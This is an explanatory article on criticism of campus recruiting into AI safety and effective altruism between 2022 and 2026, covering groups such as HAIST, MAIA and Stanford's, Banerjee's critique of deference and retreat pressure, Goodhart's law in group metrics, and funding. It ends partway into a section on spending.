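# Criticism of aggressive university recruiting into AI safety

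## What did the campus groups do, and why did it become controversial?

In 2022 and 2023, student groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Columbia and other universities tried to draw talented students into careers in AI safety. They ran reading courses and weekend retreats, opened offices, and introduced promising members to people working in the field. Outside donors funded most of this and paid some of the student organisers. The groups grew fast. By the summer of 2023, former organisers, journalists and academics were criticising them, though their reasons differed and they were not always talking about the same groups.

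"AI safety" can mean any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with how people in the field talk about their work. In the campus debate, the term refers more narrowly to research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction.

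Many of the students came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways to help others. Its early followers compared charities by lives saved per dollar. Many later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, even a modest chance that AI causes human extinction can outweigh most present problems, because extinction would prevent the lives of all future people, who could vastly outnumber those alive now. *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023), a feature by Scott and Wall-Feng in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the university's EA group read Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* together. The book puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next century at one in ten.

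### Why funders looked to students

Effective altruism had more money than people to spend it on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that the movement had about $46 billion in committed donations and about 7,400 active members. The committed funding had grown by roughly 37% a year since 2015, while membership had recently grown by 10 to 20% a year.

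An example in the same article, using partly invented numbers, shows why the gap widened. Suppose that in 2015 donors had $10 billion, yielding 2% a year, and wanted to employ 30% of 2,500 people at $100,000 each. Salaries would take $75 million of the $200 million income, leaving $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, salaries would take $225 million of $1 billion, leaving $775 million. The real totals were rough estimates (the $46 billion could "easily be off by $10 billion"). The scarce people were those able to run big projects, evaluate grants and find good uses for large sums. Few undergraduates can do these things, so recruiting them meant betting that they would be able to some years later.

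In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), William MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, argued for taking such bets. He estimated that about $200 million of spending had by then brought in more than $30 billion, a return of 150 to 1, and concluded that building the community was a very good investment. He also warned that extravagance on campuses would put off the morally serious students the movement most wanted.

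A large part of that $30 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the 80,000 Hours tally, FTX money made up more than a third of the total. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* recounts that FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its grant-making Future Fund dissolved. The campus groups carried on because their main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money came mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

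Open Philanthropy had explained its reasoning three months before the crash in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* (2022), where Bergal and Zabel offered to pay student organisers and cover their groups' expenses. They wrote that money was abundant, that few people wanted to work on longtermist projects, and that transformative AI might arrive soon. They had also surveyed people whose work they valued, and many credited a student group with setting them on their path.

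### Two kinds of group

Open Philanthropy funded two kinds of campus group, which people in the later debate often treat as one. EA groups introduce effective altruism in general, with AI as one topic among several, while AI safety groups cover only AI safety. The main AI safety groups discussed here are the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), which the undergraduates Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded in spring 2022, and its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). HAIST has since become AISST, which MAIA spells out as the AI Student Safety Team.

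Zabel argued for funding AI safety groups on the grounds that most people already think human extinction would be terrible and need "no fancy philosophy" to want to prevent it. A club that first asks its members to accept a whole moral outlook will lose many of them. She also thought an AI safety group could pay its organisers well without looking odd, since it does not imply that it has found the best possible use of money.

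Organisers at Stanford reached a similar view from experience and separated their AI activities from their EA group in spring 2022. Gabriel Mukobi, who led the new group, explained in *The Tree of Life* (2022) that talks on AI had attracted students the EA group had never reached, while some existing members complained that the EA group now seemed to be only about AI. His plan began with mass invitations, free food and free books. A reading group would then act as a "funnel" to test students' interest and ability, and those who came through it would get regular one-to-one meetings, co-working sessions and professional contacts. Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who moved into useful AI safety careers and would not otherwise have done so. By June 2023, he reported that the group had departed a good deal from this plan.

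AI safety groups and EA groups were never fully separate. Scott and Wall-Feng describe HAIST as "not an EA organization" but found that it shared members and funders with Harvard's EA group. Davies had invited HAIST's first members individually, and most were students who had already read *The Precipice* or finished a course on effective altruism or AI safety. The EA groups also leaned towards AI. Zazie Huml, who later ran global health projects for Harvard's EA group, told Scott and Wall-Feng that the group was "only focused on longtermism and AI" when Huml first joined. The two kinds of group have since become more separate. There are now about 70 AI safety groups, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, and Open Philanthropy (2024) stopped accepting applications from EA groups to its organiser fellowship at the end of that year.

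### The introductory fellowship

Newcomers usually joined an EA group through its introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* describes a format in which 3 to 10 people meet weekly for 6 to 10 weeks, and many groups use the course as an early or middle stage of their recruiting funnel. The current online version, *Intro to effective altruism*, takes about two hours of preparation and an hour and a half of discussion a week.

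Williams College's *Introductory Fellowship* sets out an eight-week syllabus. Students first consider why it is worth thinking carefully about how they spend time and money helping others. In the second week they compare the results of different efforts, using global poverty as the example. In the third they ask whether animals matter morally and learn about expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Week four introduces threats to humanity's survival, chiefly pandemics. Week five covers longtermism and forecasting, and week six covers the possibility that transformative AI will arrive this century. Students read critiques of these ideas in week seven and turn to their own careers in week eight.

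Several of these weeks introduce premises that later weeks rely on. A student who has agreed to compare causes by scale, take small chances of huge losses seriously and count future people will find the argument about AI in week six hard to resist, and the critiques come only afterwards. This may just be a sensible teaching order, but a former president of Columbia's EA group later parodied it week by week.

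It is harder to establish what the sessions were like. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on one at Harvard, where the EA group's seven-week version, the Arete Fellowship, had about 40 students in autumn 2022. The leaders defined terms, asked which of four recommended charities each student would choose, and let them argue. One student asked whether vegetables might do better than vitamin supplements. Nobody pressed for a single answer on the harder questions, and the reporters felt it was like an ordinary class. But one of the fellowship's chairs had suggested that session, and it covered global health, so their visit is weak evidence about the weeks on extinction and AI.

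### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

HAIST and MAIA introduced students directly to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), by Davies and his fellow organisers, describes their autumn semester. At its start, about 15 students from the two universities met weekly to read alignment papers. Within three months, more than 230 people had applied for an introductory course, about 130 had enrolled in its 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending. Enrolment was about three times that of Harvard's Arete Fellowship in the same term.

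The organisers advertised the course on the mailing lists, websites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes. They also looked for well-connected students in friend and problem-set groups and asked them to recommend it to peers by direct message. Their pitch presented alignment as a set of "unique and interesting technical problems" that also happened to be extremely important, and put much less emphasis on altruism.

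Appealing to curiosity can attract people who do not share the organisers' worry. In a comment on the post, an organiser of a similar group at the University of Southern California agreed that students cared most about the technical side, and said a good share of the group's members still doubted that advanced AI threatened human survival this century. The organiser planned to give the argument for this risk more time in the syllabus.

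HAIST and MAIA adapted their teaching material from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. They expanded it from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings so that participants could eat and do all the reading in the room. When the first reading group of the week got little out of a text, the organisers tried to replace that text before the other groups met. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. In a typical EA fellowship, by contrast, the discussion leader is often an undergraduate who took the course about a year earlier.

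The organisers picked out participants who combined strong interest with technical skill and put them in touch with "top professionals and organizations" through one-to-one conversations and at retreats. They held two retreats that semester, with 85 attendees in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the safety laboratory Redwood Research. At each retreat, several participants said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field.

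HAIST also opened an office for reading groups, co-working and weekly socials. Two courses on AI policy kept 14 of their 15 students. A research programme matched 20 students with mentors. In a comment under the post, one organiser guessed that almost none of the students had done research before and thought they benefited mostly from learning how. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week running everything, and several worked on it nearly full time.

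The post describes several problems. Far more participants dropped out at MIT, perhaps because MAIA had no office, started later and enrolled fewer groups of friends. The organisers put so much effort into the introductory course that they neglected members who already knew the material. They also divided the work badly among themselves, and the research programme began only in late October, too late for most students to do much. Many participants liked the sessions on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) best, but these came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

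These are all faults of management and teaching. The organisers did not discuss whether participants had weighed the case for AI risk themselves or picked it up from the people around them, and that became the critics' main question.

### How the argument developed

Outsiders objected mostly to the groups' focus on extinction from AI. A July 2023 Washington Post story, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), quoted Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, as saying "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists held that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that both kinds of harm arise when AI systems behave in ways their programmers did not intend, and that too few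 people were working on the speculative kind.

Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, objected instead that students were taking their ideas from online forums, in "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's plan partly supports this criticism, since he meant to avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". The criticism fits Harvard and MIT less well, because many doctoral students led the reading groups there.

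The criticism that caused the most stir inside the movement came from its own members and concerned EA groups. No critique of similar weight seems to name HAIST or MAIA. Scott and Wall-Feng come closest, with some reporting on HAIST's funding in a long article about Harvard's EA group. The Post focused on Stanford and mentioned Harvard and MIT only in a list of campuses. In *Are we cooked?*, the student blogger edwardf8 (2026) left a joint retreat of the two groups with mixed feelings but thought it was a good chance to hear new views. Claims about HAIST and MAIA based on EA groups' experience are therefore arguments by analogy.

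The main events ran as follows.

- April 2022: Trevor Levin, an organiser at Harvard, urged student groups to hold more retreats.
- Spring 2022: HAIST began and Stanford's organisers split their group. MacAskill wrote about the new money, and *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) questioned the drive to produce "Highly Engaged EAs", the strongly committed members whose number groups used as a measure of success.
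- August 2022: Open Philanthropy announced its fellowships for organisers.
- November 2022: FTX collapsed. In the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI risk soon became an ordinary topic on campus.
- December 2022: HAIST and MAIA published their account of the autumn.
- March 2023: The Harvard Crimson counted 35 members in HAIST and roughly 50 more students in its course. Scott and Wall-Feng's feature followed eight days later.
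- July 2023: the Washington Post story appeared.
- August 2023: Columbia's former EA president published Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), the best known of the insider critiques. Later that month *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023) raised similar worries about AI safety groups in general, without naming any.

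## Did recruiting replace students' own judgement with deference and pressure?

Dave Banerjee took Columbia's introductory fellowship as a first-year student, ran the university's EA group for a year, and then left the movement. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he acknowledged that AI safety might be the most important problem of our time, but he worried about how students came to believe this. He thought they mostly adopted the belief from the people around them, who then rewarded them for holding it.

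### Banerjee's argument

He began with his own case. He loved the fellowship and asked the organisers how he could do more. Three months after getting involved, he went to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for people building longtermist communities. At the retreat he heard many ideas he knew nothing about, and mostly nodded. He knew he should not change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised it. Several months later, after rereading some of the movement's critics, he decided he "got duped".

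Meanwhile, his new opinion had made him more popular. People at EA events approved when he said he cared about AI safety, and they did not expect him to defend it. Once he began saying he might not be a longtermist, he had to explain himself. He wanted experienced members to ask newcomers more often why they took AI safety seriously. He suspected they rarely asked because they were excited and went straight to internships and training, and because asking might dissuade newcomers.

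Banerjee also described how he had treated the five participants in a fellowship he led. In the last week, he asked them which problem they thought most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He pushed the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

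AI safety was supported by 40% of the class but by everyone Banerjee encouraged to continue, so the group could shift towards AI safety without anyone changing their mind. He thought the same selection happened on a larger scale across the fellowship. Students who liked the early weeks on charities and animals but rejected the later ones on extinction, longtermism and AI could easily conclude that EA had no place for them. The students who accepted the later weeks stayed, and some of them would lead the next course.

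Every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who had arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He doubted that many people in either camp had compared causes rigorously. He accepted that everyone has to rely on others for much of this work. But because comparing causes is supposed to be central to effective altruism, few members would admit that they had taken someone's word for it.

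Banerjee suspected that he had overrated the influence of facilitators, and that people became highly engaged mainly because they already had a worldview close to EA's. If so, the groups sorted students more than they persuaded them. Sorting can still produce a group of people who take their agreement as evidence that they are right. But it does not override anyone's judgement, and the remedy is instead for an organiser to stay in touch with the other three students.

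### How a retreat could change beliefs

Banerjee thought that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system". In his account, a student arrives in an unfamiliar place, often knowing nobody, while everyone else seems to be friends. The student wants to belong, and disagreeing with the organisers would attract attention, so the student keeps quiet about any doubts. Speakers then make confident claims about subjects the student has never studied. It would be sensible to go away and read the arguments on both sides, but there is no time, and the event is meant for talking to people. After five days, the student trusts the others by default. The student can check the claims at home, but by then already believes them and would have to be argued out of them.

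Much of the persuasion probably comes from the number of people who agree. Suppose a student gives a claim even odds, and a thoughtful person is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If ten people endorse it after each working it out independently, the odds should rise to about 1,000 to 1. If all ten got the idea from the same few writers, they count as roughly one person, and the odds should rise only to about 2 to 1. If the organisers invited them because they already believed it, their agreement should not change the odds. A retreat for longtermists is close to the last case. Banerjee's caution about each conversation was therefore not enough, because the conversations were not independent.

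One commenter on his post had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose reasoning workshops deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds. The commenter thought this inherently risky, but had admired the staff for using it only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff were convinced that humanity had to reduce the risk of extinction, yet the commenter never heard them apply the techniques to AI safety. Learning that student retreats used such an atmosphere to promote a cause made the commenter much less keen on the university recruiting pipeline. This is only one person's testimony, but the commenter knew the method firsthand and did not object to it in itself.

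Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, defended retreats in another comment. McCurdy agreed that their effects vary a great deal and apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of the Centre's events. But McCurdy argued that retreats give people time they rarely set aside to think about large questions and what they might do differently as a result. Retreats also introduce them to people who have acted on their answers, which McCurdy thought makes doing so seem possible. McCurdy had often felt out of place at the first few retreats too, but still found them hugely valuable. It helped to have another community to go back to, where people would challenge the new ideas, and McCurdy wanted every student to have one.

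Much depends on what students already believe when they arrive. A student who has thought about AI risk for a year without acting on it may need exactly what McCurdy describes, but one who first hears the argument on Friday evening needs a few weeks to read about it. Banerjee himself later invited new members like this from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania to a retreat. He convinced none of them to take EA seriously, and felt that he had failed. His disappointment suggests that organisers can try to convert students without admitting it. The result also suggests that retreats are less powerful than his theory implies.

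### How well the criticism holds up

One reader rightly thought the cohort of five was weak evidence of groupthink, because a class that splits three ways looks more like disagreement. The same reader proposed checking whether a student can explain the reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard, which is a better test than whether the student has a background in AI.

Another commenter asked whether people need a background in climate science before they may call climate change the most important problem. Banerjee had anticipated this objection, saying that mainstream causes deserve more initial trust. The commenter replied that this was just deference to wider society, whose way of choosing causes is not very reliable either. A narrower version of Banerjee's distinction still holds. A student who worries about climate change relies on a broad scientific consensus, while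 a student who worried about extinction from AI in 2023 was relying on one side of a dispute among experts. That difference is a reason to tell students about the dispute, but a poor reason to treat their conclusion as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Beginners also have to rely on other people to some extent. One reader pointed out that undergraduates new to these questions are badly placed to do original work on them, so most unsurprisingly end up with the movement's most popular view. The same reader had watched fellowship sessions at Ivy League universities and seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation. Someone else replied that judging an argument as well as one can is different from adopting the consensus. Both can lead to the same opinion, so counting how many students choose AI safety cannot show which of the two they did.

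Testimony from other campuses is mixed. One former organiser reported an almost identical experience, and left because others in the club would not engage with criticism of AI safety. Another commenter gave a clear, though anecdotal, example of social pressure. They had met a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they actually prioritised, said mental health.

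An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, by contrast, recognised none of the problems Banerjee described and suggested that only Columbia needed fixing. But the Waterloo group helped people with projects, such as a cheap air purifier, and did not run an introductory fellowship or try to turn students into EAs. Its experience shows that a student group can avoid these problems, but it is weak evidence that a group built around a fellowship will.

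A facilitator of the Centre's online fellowship had decided against starting a local group in Cyprus, fearing it would drift towards a single cause. Online, by contrast, the facilitator found that participants had no hierarchy to impress and went on to work on AI safety, climate change, biological risks and new charities. A member of the Centre's online team likewise guessed that much of the problem lay in personal dynamics rather than the curriculum, in which case rearranging the syllabus would do little to fix it.

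The source of the pressure is less clear. Some commenters said that senior EAs had pressed them hard on why they worried about AI and made them answer counterarguments. One thought the people who rewarded weak reasoning were group leaders and fellow students, especially in casual conversation, where saying that AI is dangerous "fits in". McCurdy said that roughly the most common reason the Centre declined to support a group was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. The Centre's interviewers put several counterarguments to applicants, though McCurdy conceded that some unsuitable people still got through.

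### MacAskill's comment

William MacAskill replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. His biggest worry about his views was that they might have been very different had he moved in different circles. He thought it very hard for any group to work out what is true and change the world at the same time. A member who believes the end is near sees someone who disagrees as at best useless and at worst a source of harmful misinformation. Local groups could make this worse, because an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

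He also said that the movement's core researchers were often less certain than its general atmosphere suggested. Most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, were fairly sceptical that AI threatened human survival. If he was right, some students were deferring to a consensus that the researchers they saw as authorities did not share.

MacAskill's main proposal was a separate movement for AI safety. He wanted much more spending on AI safety, but feared that without its own movement it would "end up eating EA", which he thought would be a major loss. Some readers disliked the idea. One had come to AI safety through EA's principles and did not want EA to push such people out. Another said that shared conferences and groups at least kept people with different priorities talking. A separate AI safety group is more candid about its subject, but it will also have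 fewer members inclined to ask whether the subject deserves so much attention.

### Do AI safety groups have the same problem?

Much of Banerjee's complaint does not apply to AI safety groups. He objected that EA groups invited students to an open inquiry into how to do good and then steered them to one answer. Students who join an AI safety group know from its name what the organisers believe, as they would in a climate club. HAIST's discussion leaders, mostly PhD students, could also address technical objections that an undergraduate might have to dismiss. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a 2023 comparison of the two kinds of group, listed the AI groups' stronger focus on the subject itself as an advantage.

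An August 2023 forum post on reasoning in AI safety outreach argued that a group can be open about its subject and still argue badly for it. People who recruit for the field want recruits, so they have less reason to worry about whether their arguments are sound, and many are not experts in AI. For example, an organiser might quote the share of researchers who see a given chance of catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree. Or they might present instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and resources) as inevitable, when the argument rests on disputed assumptions about how AI systems pursue reward. According to the post, participants skim the readings, go along with the facilitator and leave believing the conclusion, some of them despite noticing that they are confused.

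The proposed remedies were mostly simple. Organisers should write out their arguments in detail, look at them sceptically, and check the technical claims with someone who knows machine learning. Groups should read during meetings, begin discussion by asking someone to summarise the argument, and see whether participants can make a strong case for and against it. They should invite disagreement, push back on weak ideas from any side, and stop holding conversations to persuade people.

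The post also included points for the opposite case. People may do useful work without being able to defend the whole argument for it, and too much scrutiny might leave them confused and inactive. Alignment researchers also disagree so much that what looks like bad reasoning may only be a different starting point. The first point is plausible for an engineer with a well-defined task. It is less plausible for a student choosing which problem to work on, because a mistaken picture of the danger can lead to years of research on the wrong thing.

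Organisers were divided about how candid groups should be. At a workshop in August 2024, described in *AI Safety University Organizing*, they voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risk explicitly, but 8 to 3.5 against the claim that groups should be "as truthful as possible" in outreach, "including being ~doomy". Because the claim combined truthfulness with doominess, some of the eight may have objected only to the doominess. Still, most of those who voted evidently thought groups should leave some sincere views about AI out of their outreach.

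### The students and the professors

In September 2022 Mukobi, of Stanford's AI safety group, emailed the university's student mailing lists about a seminar that counted for course credit. According to the Anchorage Daily News version of the Washington Post story, the email said that success with AI might bring a world free of disease and poverty, and that failure might mean extinction. It also promised free boba tea. It did not mention EA or longtermism. That omission is defensible given the case for separate AI safety groups, but the email told students nothing about the movement the group had just split from.

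Mukobi's plan to avoid "unaligned AI professors" looks milder in context. He meant professors who did not think AI alignment was worth working on, and he worried about the new group's reputation among them. The newspaper left out the end of his sentence, where he said the policy would last only until the group had "a more solid reputation" and perhaps until relations between the two research communities improved. He also planned to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, and hoped to attach the group to one of two existing Stanford centres.

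The professors who thought concern about AI risk was mistaken were probably the people on campus best able to explain why. Even if a group put off approaching them only until it was well established, it would have taught its first members without their input. The 2023 outreach post instead recommended that organisers stay in touch with the wider machine learning community.

Paul Edwards, the Stanford teacher who complained that students took their ideas from online forums, noticed that writers there revised their posts in response to comments, much as academics do after peer review. He found the posts very readable but thought they lacked the precision that comes from expert vetting. According to the forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, Edwards himself co-directed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which sponsored a student AI safety group.

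Edwards's own case against an AI takeover was brief, at least as the newspaper reported it. He said there were too many humans in the loop, and would be for another 20 or 30 years. Students would have been right to question that too. His teaching partner Steve Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive, so more contact with professors would have let students hear two informed people disagree, rather than just hear more scepticism. By the time of the article, Edwards thought there should be room to study AI safety, and was pleased that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in "a regular Stanford class".

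### What changed after 2023

Relations with professors have improved at some universities. The organisers at the 2024 workshop were very confident that most large groups did too little to reach faculty members. At Georgia Tech, student organisers Yixiong and Parv wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that they had long struggled to find mentors because no professors were actively interested. A year later, the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) reported that the group had met one-to-one with about eight new professors, and that at least six had verbally committed to contribute to a research centre. Georgia Tech promoted the group in a news item in April 2026. By contrast, Lucy and Josh, who founded a group at the University of British Columbia, wrote in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they had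 little time for faculty outreach and found few professors who clearly shared their concerns.

Edwards's complaint now applies to much of the field these students hope to join. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of that community.) Researchers have reasons to work this way, since conference review takes months while results quickly become outdated, overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT, and machine learning researchers of every kind now post their work before review. But academics who study language models complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. Students who learn the subject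 only within this community may never hear that objection.

Teaching has changed less clearly. Organisers at the 2024 workshop voted 9 to 2 for reading during sessions, one of the remedies proposed the year before. Two years later, Georgia Tech's organisers were still considering returning to this because many participants did not do the reading. They also planned to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on strategy and "motivating AI safety". This could help students examine the basic argument, which a technical course may take for granted. It could also turn the course into a longer sales pitch, and none of the changes they listed was about opposing arguments. They do look for recruits who are aware of uncertainties and revise their views when they see new evidence. They also report that almost everyone likely to stay in the field had shown interest early on, which fits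 Banerjee's suspicion that groups select people who are already receptive more than they change people's minds.

The group in British Columbia is the best counterexample to the idea that these courses overwhelm students' judgement. Josh began the year believing that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade, and was confused when participants disagreed. Their career intentions barely changed. The founders had welcomed people with any concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction, and those who cared most about extinction were consistently in the minority. Most members wanted to talk more about present-day risks, which led to a "tug-of-war". Lucy and Josh now advise new organisers who want to focus on catastrophe to start small, make large-scale risks part of the group's culture, and only then expand. That would spare organisers the tug-of-war, but it would have alarmed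 Banerjee, because newcomers would meet a consensus that the founders had built before they arrived.

A retreat that MAIA and its Harvard counterpart held in March 2026 had most of the features that worried Banerjee. The student blogger edwardf8, from Carnegie Mellon, listed their opinions on the flight there and checked three days later which ones remained. At a talk on the first evening, the audience estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various conditions. On the second day, the student talked and thought almost continuously from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day. Only one of the second day's speakers came from academia. Many people said that superintelligent AI could arrive within two to six years, and some questioned whether an academic career would have enough impact.

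The student, edwardf8, came away from the workshop thinking that there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research soon, and that working at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong. The student felt alone for a few days afterwards, and learned that others who attend such workshops feel the same. But edwardf8 had also argued with people on the bus home, still favoured strong regulation, still planned to go to graduate school, and still thought the community paid too little attention to dangers from AI systems that fall short of superintelligence.

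## Did the money and the methods attract the wrong people?

Banerjee's criticism was mostly about students who stayed in EA groups, whereas *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which appeared more than a year earlier, was about those who left or never joined. Its author had known about effective altruism for years before university but avoided the local group. The group invited students to book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice. This reminded the author of student religious groups. Other students then said confidently that the movement wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. The author changed their mind only after getting to know some older members, who never tried to convert anyone.

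Several friends had similar stories. One liked the ideas at an introductory talk but felt she could not be only partly involved, so she stayed out. Another took an introductory fellowship where the organisers invited criticism in the first session and thanked him for his, but gave him no satisfying answer and later built on the claims he had disputed. A third freely described EA as a cult, although he had apparently never been to an EA event. These are all friends of one person, and the first is an odd example of a lost recruit, because she went into a career that 80,000 Hours recommends anyway.

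### A number that rewards quick agreement

The author blamed the way groups measured success. The movement's strategists wanted it to grow, but also to reason well and work well together. By the time this plan reached an organiser a year into university, it had shrunk to making other people enthusiastic and increasing the number of highly engaged EAs by the summer.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. The number of committed members may be a fair guide to a group's health while nobody is trying to raise it, since good discussions tend to keep people coming. But an organiser who tries to raise the number will find it quicker to look for people who agree easily, and the count then goes up even if the discussions get worse.

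The post illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice has argued with communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, so she expects people with a new worldview to have arguments she cannot answer on the spot. She suspends judgement and disputes some assumptions in the first session, and the facilitators thank her and carry on. Bob has arrived at university feeling aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do. He finds the arguments persuasive and hopes they are right, but he could not tell if they were wrong.

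An organiser who has a target to meet will spend a spare hour on Bob. That may be the right choice at the time, but if every group makes it, the movement slowly fills with people like Bob, and some of them become organisers who recruit in the same way.

One commenter called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and said it is just as easy to imagine a sceptic who joins and an aimless believer who leaves for another society's stall. Some sceptics do join. Jessica McCurdy of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replying to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, recalled joining partly because her university's group was so sceptical about everything. The post's story of Alice and Bob explains how a group could go wrong, but the post has no data on how many groups did.

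Such data would be hard to collect. People who leave after one talk rarely explain why, and a vague excuse is the easiest answer if someone asks. People who stay away because a friend called the group a cult never meet an organiser. HAIST and MAIA knew that more than half of those who enrolled in autumn 2022 had stopped attending, but could only suggest reasons why MIT lost more of them. The author advised offering pizza to former participants, including those who had not seemed especially promising, in exchange for feedback.

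A long-standing organiser in Cambridge, England, gave the closest thing to a count. At a freshers' fair, staff at a related group's stall just past the EA stall overheard about ten groups of three people saying that EA was a cult. That was 1 to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by. The true share who thought so was probably higher, since most people don't voice their opinions within earshot of a stall. Another commenter saw little reason to worry about a few sarcastic teenagers and wanted to hear from capable people who had considered the movement carefully and rejected it. The Cambridge organiser replied that many of these students would become influential, and that their friends were listening to them.

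Rapid growth makes all this harder to correct. If a movement doubles every year, half its members have belonged for less than a year. Suppose an organiser recruits ten committed members and then graduates, and two of the ten become organisers who do the same. After five years there are 32 organisers, all using roughly the same method. The method that is easiest to copy soon brings in most of the new members, and few people have been around long enough to notice its faults. The author knew of people running student groups who had discovered effective altruism less than ten months before.

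### Scripts and contact databases

Some organisers introduced people to EA by reading from a prepared script, and some recorded details of private conversations in a contact database without asking. The author found both practices repellent, and thought the entrepreneurs and government officials the movement wanted would probably feel the same. One friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written. The author was most troubled that many organisers did not see why anyone would mind. One admitted that, if there were a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

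A script may have an innocent purpose, such as helping a nervous 19-year-old explain a difficult idea accurately. The databases are harder to defend, because asking permission takes very little effort. The author proposed that groups avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they learned about it, and that organisers who could not tell ask a few friends outside the movement.

Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports AI safety student groups, is now piloting a much larger database called Talent Commons, through which organisations can share information about job applicants and programme participants. Kairos describes it as "consent-first" and says that candidates will be able to see everything in their profiles, add to it and opt out. This addresses the complaint about secrecy, but a poor impression that once stayed in one club's spreadsheet could now reach many of the field's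 employers.

### The skills the groups were looking for

*Bad Omens* also questioned whether the groups were recruiting people with the right skills. Jobs at EA organisations had far more applicants than places, yet the movement's leaders still reported shortages of some skills. They ranked technical AI expertise sixth among the skills needed, behind, in order, government and policy expertise, management, setting priorities, founding organisations and dealing well with others one to one.

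The author thought that people who excelled in some of the first five areas were less likely to commit quickly. The claim is most convincing for setting priorities, since someone good at that will look for flaws in an argument before accepting it. It is less clear why a talented manager would be slow to join, unless managers particularly dislike sales techniques.

AI safety was partly an exception. The author accepted that seeking full commitment broadly made sense there, because one person working on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important but will not change careers. In government, by contrast, a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered the ideas and will take a phone call might be worth more than one devoted EA. This part of the criticism therefore applies much less to HAIST and MAIA than to EA groups. But the author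 added that a few researchers account for most of the progress in AI safety and have unusually good judgement, so a group that puts off people like Alice may gain other recruits but lose the best ones. The author gave no evidence for this, but it would be a serious loss if true.

People in AI safety have since become concerned about the shortage of managers and founders. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field's biggest gap was now in generalists, who run projects and organisations, rather than researchers. Kairos trains generalists, so it has an interest in saying this, but other training programmes have also shifted towards them. HAIST and MAIA's technical pitch was a sensible way to find researchers in 2022, and Kairos says that generalists became the main shortage only as the supply of researchers improved. A group that still recruits with a technical pitch will miss many of the people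 that AI safety organisations now say the field needs.

### Did free dinners and flights attract the wrong people?

In April 2022, while FTX was still funding the movement, George Rosenfeld worried about how the movement's spending looked and how it affected people's judgement. Rosenfeld, who later joined Open Philanthropy, still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile.

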